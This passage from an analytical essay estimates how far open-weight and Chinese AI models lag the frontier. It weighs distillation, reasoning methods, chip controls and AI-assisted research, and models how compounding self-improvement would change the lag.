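In his essay, Ho roughly estimates that distillation could let a follower manage with several times less compute across a broad range of abilities, though probably not ten times less. He calls the evidence patchy. One piece is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with six times fewer tokens. Its developers also used other techniques, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving there. Ho also notes that distillation can't replace the large-scale reinforcement learning that reasoning models need.

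### The spread of reasoning methods

A new method can change the lag even if compute stays the same. For example, developers train reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1-preview by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, so that the models learn to try several approaches and correct their mistakes.

Epoch AI links the frontier's acceleration in April 2024 to reasoning models and the leaders' growing use of reinforcement learning. It notes that METR's time horizons also began growing 40% faster that October. April is five months before o1-preview was released, so either the estimated date is a little early or something else had already begun to speed up the frontier. Either way, the acceleration came before coding agents, so a faster frontier need not come from AI assistance.

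DeepSeek released R1 only 130 days after o1-preview. It built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, a model without reasoning that had come out less than a month earlier, so comparing the two shows how much reasoning added. V3 scored 133.1 on the ECI and R1 scored 139.7. At the frontier's usual pace, that 6.6-point gain takes nearly six months.

Ho suggests that followers can copy quickly because they learn from a breakthrough what is possible and then work to reproduce it. He has heard, but can't confirm, that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. In biology, academics came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months. They had only a high-level description of how it worked and used perhaps half the compute.

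A follower that copies a method may still fall behind as leaders scale it up. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026. Copying reasoning may have taken little compute in January 2025, when everyone was doing it on a small scale, but keeping up may have taken a lot a year later. This would explain why the lag was shortest just after R1 and then grew, even if AI assistance gave leaders no advantage. The explanation is plausible but untested, because followers haven't published enough about their own spending on reinforcement learning.

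### Cheaper catch-up

Followers also benefit from what the field learns about training models with less compute. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) argues that publishing code and weights has helped Chinese developers stay near the frontier despite having fewer chips. But leaders can read the same papers and download the same models, so published methods reduce the compute gap only if followers gain more from them than leaders do.

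But even equal gains for leader and follower affect the time lag. If the compute needed for a given ability falls quickly, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute soon has enough to match the leader's old model. Estimates of this rate differ widely. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for language models falls by a factor of about 3 a year. Epoch AI later estimated about 6, with a range from 1 to 50. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, estimated 16 to 60 specifically for catch-up.

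The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues measured how well models up to 2023 predict text, which leaves out most of the gains developers now get after initial training, such as those from reinforcement learning. An estimate based on ability test scores includes those gains. Its range is so wide partly because developers increased their compute and improved their methods over the same years, so the two effects are hard to separate.

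The MIRI estimate is higher because it starts from an ability that some model has already reached and measures how much less compute later models need to match it. Later developers can copy the method, distil the original model and skip the experiments that failed. The first model to reach a level may also have used more compute than it needed, and later models may be tuned to the tests. A single pair of models can give an extreme rate. For example, R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview and outscored it on the ECI. If R1 used a tenth of the compute, the compute needed fell at a rate of more than 600-fold a year, which nobody would expect to continue.

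The next table shows the lag that each estimate implies for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute. The lags in the last column apply if both companies triple their compute every year, a rate chosen only for illustration.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Lag if compute stays constant | Lag if compute triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 13 months |
| 6 times | 15 months | 10 months |
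| 16 times | 10 months | 7 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 5 months |

Open-weight models have mostly been four to eight months behind on the ECI since 2025, which fits the MIRI range best. That makes sense, because the MIRI estimate includes the copying and distillation that followers do. This comparison is only a rough check, since a tenfold gap in companies' total compute doesn't necessarily mean a tenfold gap in the compute they use for their best models.

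This route cannot eliminate the lag. Ho notes that even if a follower understood a leader's new method on the day of release, it would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

The same formula can roughly estimate the effect of distillation. If distillation saves a follower two-thirds of its compute, and other improvements cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 to 6 a year while compute triples, then losing distillation would add roughly four and a half to six months to the lag. Higher estimates of those improvements don't suit this calculation because they already include distillation. The result is very uncertain, but it is larger than the increase in the open-weight lag between 2025 and early 2026. Even a modest change in access to leading models could therefore hide the effect of AI assistance or be mistaken for it.

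Easier catch-up can narrow the lag over time only if catching up gets easier at an increasing rate. Successive estimates rose from 3 to 6 to 60, but this doesn't show that the rate has increased, because the later estimates measure something different.

### Separating the causes

| Cause | Dates | Expected effect on the time lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chip shortages and export controls | Controls since 2022, reported slowdowns in 2025 and 2026, rental rule in November 2026 | Longer if the shortage worsens |
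| Distillation | Alleged since January 2025 | Shorter |
| Defences against distillation | From February 2026, stronger by October | Longer |
| Reasoning methods | o1-preview in September 2024, R1 in January 2025 | Longer at first, then shorter as followers copy, perhaps longer again as leaders scale up |
| Cheaper catch-up | Throughout | Shorter if it speeds up |
| AI assistance | Coding from 2025, research in 2026 | Longer if leaders gain more than followers |

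A before-and-after comparison measures only the sum of these effects. If the lag grew by three months, AI assistance might have added all three while the other effects cancelled out. Or chip shortages might have added four months and distillation removed one, while AI assistance had no effect. A longer series of measurements wouldn't help much, because AI assistance, chip shortages and distillation all grew over the same two years.

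The causes also affect each other. A developer needs chips to run thousands of AI agents, so a chip shortage reduces the help a follower gets from AI. A follower can also use the leading models it distils to write its code, so blocking its accounts may cut off both uses. Some of the fall in the cost of catching up may itself be due to AI assistance. If so, giving each cause its own share of the lag would be wrong, even with perfect data.

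Researchers could learn more by comparing followers that differ in one respect. For example, American developers of open-weight models can buy Nvidia's chips freely. If their lag grew as much as Chinese developers' lag, export controls would be unlikely to explain the increase. But few American companies release open-weight models near the frontier, and those that do may keep their best models closed, so the comparison would include only a handful of releases.

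The causes of a wider lag will probably become harder to separate over the next year. Qian reports that people in Washington want stricter export controls and stronger measures against distillation to extend the US lead, and lists self-improving AI as another way to widen the gap. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, they will have done so while the leaders had more help from AI and the followers had fewer chips and less access to the leaders' models.

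## What a faster leader should do to the lag

An analyst looking for the effect of AI assistance in the measured lags needs to know how large a change to expect and how soon. In a simple model, the time lag barely changes for the first six months even if the leader suddenly becomes twice as fast.

### A follower whose speed doesn't change

Suppose a leader and a follower both improve by v points a month, with the follower L months behind. On day 0 the leader starts improving s times as fast, while the follower continues at v points a month.

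After T months, the follower is v × (T − L) points above the leader's score on day 0. The leader, gaining s × v points a month, needed only (T − L)/s months to get that far. The time lag is the time that has passed since then:

T − (T − L)/s = (L + (s − 1)T)/s

This applies once T is at least L. Before that, the lag stays at L, but the point gap grows from the first day and is v × (L + (s − 1)T) after T months.

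The next table gives the results for a starting lag of four months and a starting speed of 14 points a year, Epoch AI's figure for the frontier. The starting gap is 4.7 points.

| Leader's speed-up | Months since | Time lag in months | Point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 6 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| 1.2 times | 12 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| 1.5 times | 6 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 1.5 times | 12 | 6.7 | 11.7 |
| 2 times | 6 | 5.0 | 11.7 |
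| 2 times | 12 | 8.0 | 18.7 |

Six months after the leader doubles its speed, the time lag has grown by 25% and the point gap by 150%. The point gap is therefore the better early sign that the leader has sped up.

A modest speed-up would not be visible in either measure at first. If the leader moved at 1.2 times its earlier speed, the gap would grow by 1.4 points in six months, but Epoch AI's 90% interval for a single recent model is often four to six points wide. The time lag would take 16 months to grow by two months, compared with eight months if the leader had doubled its speed. The lag on the ECI changed by about two months between 2025 and early 2026, and that change was hard to distinguish from the effect of when a few models were released.

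Some people who study AI research closely expected only a modest effect. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted that AI would speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. If he had been right, the effect on the lag would have been too small to detect by the end of the year.

### A follower that copies

The follower in this model learns nothing from the leader, but real followers learn a great deal. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. A follower can distill the leader's models, use methods that others have already shown to work, and wait a few months to buy the same training data for much less. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if their developers couldn't follow American companies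 in these ways.

Copying should be easier for a follower that is further behind, because there is more left to copy. The simplest way to model this is to say that the follower gains a points a month from its own research and also copies a fixed share k of the point gap each month. If the leader gains u points a month and the gap is G, then

monthly change in G = u − a − kG

The gap stops changing when it reaches (u − a)/k. If the leader speeds up, the gap grows, which gives the follower more to copy. The follower then speeds up until it is as fast as the leader, and the gap settles at a new, higher level.

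Suppose half of the follower's 14 points a year come from its own research and the other half from copying an eighth of the gap each month. The gap then holds steady at 4.7 points, a lag of four months. If the leader doubles its speed, the gap grows to 14 points, with half of the increase coming in the first five and a half months. At that speed, 14 points is a lag of only six months.

The lag settles at (1 − a/u)/k, so in this example it can never settle above eight months, however fast the leader becomes. If the follower only copied, the lag would always return to its starting value.

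The share k matters as much as the leader's speed. If defences against distillation halved k, the lag in the example would grow from four months to eight even if the leader's speed stayed the same. But ChinaTalk gives a reason to think that followers will still be able to copy programming ability. Companies can hide a model's reasoning, but customers who use it for programming still see the code it writes and the actions it takes. A follower can train on those and run tests to check whether the code works. AI research is mostly software work, so the ability that would drive compounding is also among the easiest to copy.

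The model's weak point is that k stays the same however large the gap becomes. A follower may be unable to use the leader's newest methods without far more chips, or may never see them if the leader keeps its best models internal. If copying gets harder as the gap grows, the gap may not settle.

### A follower that gets help too

AI can also speed up the follower. If it makes the follower f times as fast on the same day that the leader becomes s times as fast, the lag becomes

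(L + (s − f)T)/s

once the follower has passed the leader's score from day 0. If both double their speed, the point gap stays at 4.7, but the time lag falls from four months to two, because the faster leader covers those 4.7 points in half the time.

If the leader doubles its speed and the follower becomes 1.6 times as fast, the lag falls from four months to two and a half, then grows by a fifth of a month each month. Ten months after the speed-up, it is back at four months. An analyst who compared only the start and end of that period would find no change in the lag, although the gap in points had grown the whole time.

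This table compares the followers described so far. In each case the leader doubles its speed on day 0, when the lag is four months and the gap is 4.7 points.

| Follower | Lag after 6 months | Lag after 12 months | Lag after 24 months | Point gap after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 5.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 | 18.7 |
| Half research, half copying | 4.1 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 11.9 |
| Copying only | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
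| Becomes 1.6 times as fast | 3.2 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 10.3 |
| Also doubles its speed | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.7 |

In three of the five cases, the lag is shorter after six months than at the start, so a steady or shrinking lag is weak evidence against the claim that AI has made the leaders faster. A lag that keeps growing for two years would be strong evidence that followers were neither copying enough nor getting enough help to keep up, though it wouldn't show why.

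### When each improvement speeds up the next

The leader in these examples speeds up once, but if its gains compounded, it would keep getting faster. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter one, which could then build one smarter still. Yudkowsky argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the key issue is the return on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much further an AI can improve itself by using its intelligence to do so.

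The return has to be large enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding good ideas as researchers use up the easy ones. Davidson and Houlden model how these two effects interact in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought. They start from a standard model in growth economics in which research produces progress but each further step takes more research. Their central quantity is r, the returns to software research, defined as the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total amount of research ever done doubles.

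Suppose AI does all of the research, and doubling the software's efficiency also doubles the research that AI can do on the same chips. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. If r is 2, total research has to grow by about 41% for the software to double, and each doubling takes only 71% as long as the one before. If r is one half, total research has to grow fourfold. The AI works twice as fast after each doubling, but the next one requires four times as much research as the last, so it takes twice as long.

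Davidson and Houlden's model also includes a limit to how efficient software can become, so acceleration can't continue forever. Another parameter sets the size of the jump in speed when AI first takes over the research. They also allow for diminishing returns to parallel work, since a thousand researchers working at once get less than a thousand times as much done as one.

Cunningham and colleagues calculated a version of the same threshold, a 15% gain in research productivity per ECI point. If each point is 15% harder to gain than the last but research gets only 9% more productive, as they estimated, a company with a fixed number of staff and chips slows down by about 5% with each point and is half as fast after 13 points.

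### Why the lag can look flat until late

Suppose a leader is just above the threshold. Each point it gains makes its research just under 18% more productive but makes the next point 15% harder, for a net gain of 2.4% per point. The leader starts out gaining 14 points a year and adds no staff or chips.

| Months since the start | Leader's speed | Constant follower: lag in months | Constant follower: point gap | Follower on the same path: point gap |
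|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 times | 4.0 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| 12 | 1.5 times | 4.8 | 7.7 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 3.0 times | 8.7 | 22.8 | 12.1 |
| 30 | 6.0 times | 11.5 | 44.9 | 21.5 |

After a year of compounding, the lag behind this leader has grown by less than a month. The gap has grown by three points, which an analyst could easily attribute to one strong release. Over the next year and a half, the gap grows by another 37 points. Most of the change comes late because the leader's gains add to its speed, and it has made few gains in the first year.

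The last column shows a follower whose progress compounds in the same way, four months behind the leader. Its lag stays at four months, but the gap in ECI points grows almost fivefold. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* cites Epoch AI's rule of thumb that a gain of five ECI points roughly doubles the length of the tasks a model can complete. By that rule, the leader can initially do tasks 1.8 times as long as the follower can, and after 30 months, about 20 times as long. A constant time lag would therefore be compatible with runaway progress and with a leader whose advantage was becoming enormous.

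Amdahl's law can further delay the widening of the lag. If AI does 80% of the research work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research is five times as fast. At 95%, it is 20 times as fast. The last few kinds of work that AI learns to do therefore add far more speed than the first ones. A leader that reached 95% when its rival was still at 80% would do research four times as fast as the rival, although their models might score similarly on most tests.

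The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects a late jump of this kind. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes his argument that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from being unable to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to reportedly solving a famous open problem in 2026. But AI research could be slower to automate than mathematics, even if the thinking involved is similar, because researchers have to test a new training method on chips, whereas they can check a proof without an experiment.

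### The case for a growing lead

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known account of a leader extending its lead. In it, an American company uses its best models for AI research and so progresses faster than its competitors. Later models take over the research. According to thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the group has since shortened its timelines in response to METR's report on Anthropic. He puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project does.

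METR's report supports the idea that the speed-up could continue. The Indian Express quotes its finding of "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. But METR's view of possible obstacles changed several times during its assessment, and it said it had no confidence in this conclusion. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind it.

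Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks compounding has already begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He wants companies to slow down, but in lines that Qian quotes, he argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, and should keep that lead as large as possible.

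Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, argues that having more chips allows more experiments, so a compute advantage "compounds into algorithmic advantage" and then into a lasting lead. Anthropic considers a lead of 12 to 24 months possible if the United States tightens export controls and stops distillation, but in its other scenario, where policy doesn't change, Chinese companies catch up.

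ChinaTalk's figures can be used to estimate how much of Anthropic's range depends on compounding. The Institute for Progress estimated that the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, and that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation cuts that lead roughly in half, so stopping it completely would restore the full 13 months, which is just inside Anthropic's range. If the lead grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, as in the formula used earlier for compute gaps, a lead of 24 months would require a ratio of about 170. The upper half of Anthropic's range would probably require something more than chips and better defences, such as AI assistance that helps the leaders much more than the followers.

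Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the United States' national advantage in compute over China at nine to one and considers it more important than a few months' lead in research. He argues, as does Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, that such an advantage will matter more once the chips can also run AIs that do research. One of the objections he discusses is that China might pool its compute while the United States couldn't.

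### The case against

Naam expects rapid progress but no explosion. He calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be about five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues also put the loop below that threshold, but much closer to it, since 15% is less than twice 9%. The two estimates are far apart, nobody measures the loop's strength directly, and Naam says he could be wrong.

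Naam's strongest evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes, and the task length for July alone was much the same. *AI 2027* had forecast about 11 hours for July 2026, 44 times as long. He acknowledges that the two figures concern different tasks, but he thinks the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

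These records are good evidence that AI couldn't run a research programme alone in mid-2026. They are weaker evidence of how fast researchers can work with AI, because someone who steps in every 15 minutes can still finish much sooner than someone who does everything by hand. METR's roughly twofold speed-up came mainly from AI used as an assistant. The loop can therefore be far too weak to sustain itself and still speed up a leader enough to widen the lag.

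In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam also disputes how much a company gains from running more copies of its AI. Naam argues from experiments with groups of agents that extra agents help solve many problems faster but soon stop helping with harder ones. If so, nine times the compute yields much less than nine times the research. This weakens Parrack's argument more than the general case for AI assistance, because much of a leader's research is ordinary engineering and experiments that agents can do in parallel, and Naam agrees that they speed up this work.

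The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas make a related argument, which Noahpinion summarises. AI progress has accelerated, but each gain has cost more than the last, and their model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. This hurts the leader more than the follower, because the follower can copy an idea after the leader has paid to find it.

Amodei fears that Chinese developers would keep going at their own speed if American companies slowed down, as the constant-speed follower does. ChinaTalk expects them to slow down too, because they would have less to copy. In the example where half of the follower's progress comes from copying, the lead would settle at 2.7 months instead of four if the leader slowed by a quarter. The follower could overtake only if the leader became slower than the follower's own research, which would mean slowing by more than half. Followers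 that depend on the leader for much of their progress also speed up when it does.

### What the lags of 2025 and 2026 say about these positions

The point gap should respond to a faster leader first, so it is a useful test. The next table shows the average point gap and the average open-weight time lag by exact scores, both calculated from Epoch AI's September 2026 table.

| Period | Average point gap | Average lag in months |
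|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| January to June 2025 | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| July to December 2025 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| January to June 2026 | 9.7 | 7.0 |
| 27 July to 13 August 2026 | 5.2 | 5.0 |

During 2025 the time lag grew by more than two months while the point gap hardly changed, which is the opposite of what a faster leader would cause. The frontier advanced slightly more slowly than usual that year, so the same number of points corresponded to more months. The longer lag in 2025 therefore doesn't support any of the positions that expect compounding.

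The first half of 2026 looks more like the predictions, with the gap growing by four points. If the public frontier had begun improving twice as fast on 1 October 2025, about when Anthropic's models began to improve faster, and open-weight models had kept improving at the usual pace, the average gap would have grown by about six points.

However, the leaders' speed explains only about a third of the four points. The frontier's average score rose by 1.3 points more than usual, which corresponds to a speed-up of about 1.2 times. The rest came from the best open-weight score, which rose by 2.8 points less than usual. The chip shortages that Chinese engineers described would explain that slowdown whether or not AI was helping to build AI.

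The time lag doesn't fit the simple model any better. If the lag started at six months and the leader doubled its speed in October 2025, the lag should not have changed until April 2026. It should have averaged about 6.4 months over the first half of 2026, but it averaged 7.0. Something that began earlier must account for much of the increase since early 2025.

Kimi K3 then closed about half of the gap in a single step. Just before Moonshot's planned release of the weights on 27 July, the best open-weight model was 10.5 points behind the frontier, and K3 was 5.2 behind. A follower moving at constant speed could not have done this, but one that copies or uses AI itself could have. The 2026 data therefore fit ChinaTalk's view better than the simple argument for a growing lead. However, the smooth copying model doesn't predict a return to the old gap behind a faster leader either, and the last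 row of the table covers only 18 days.

Naam's position fits the public scores well, because the frontier stayed close to its trend until August, but it fits Anthropic's internal data less well. One of his reasons for doubt in September, according to Noahpinion's summary, was that progress showed no sign of accelerating. Two months later, METR reported a large acceleration at Anthropic. His argument that the loop is too weak to sustain itself could still hold, since AI can double a company's speed once and then run into diminishing returns.

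Anthropic's *2028* is hard to test against these lags. It predicts that followers will stay close as long as they can rent chips and distil American models, and both were still possible for most of 2026. A small lag in that period fits both its argument and the view that compounding is weak.

The available lags cannot test Amodei's claim, because he dates the acceleration to the summer of 2026. Followers were about five months behind, so the time lag could not have begun to grow until around the end of the year, even if the leaders had released every model as soon as they finished it. The point gap could have grown sooner, but Epoch AI's September table stops on 13 August. By then GPT-6 Astra had not been released, and Anthropic was still training some of the models behind METR's estimate.
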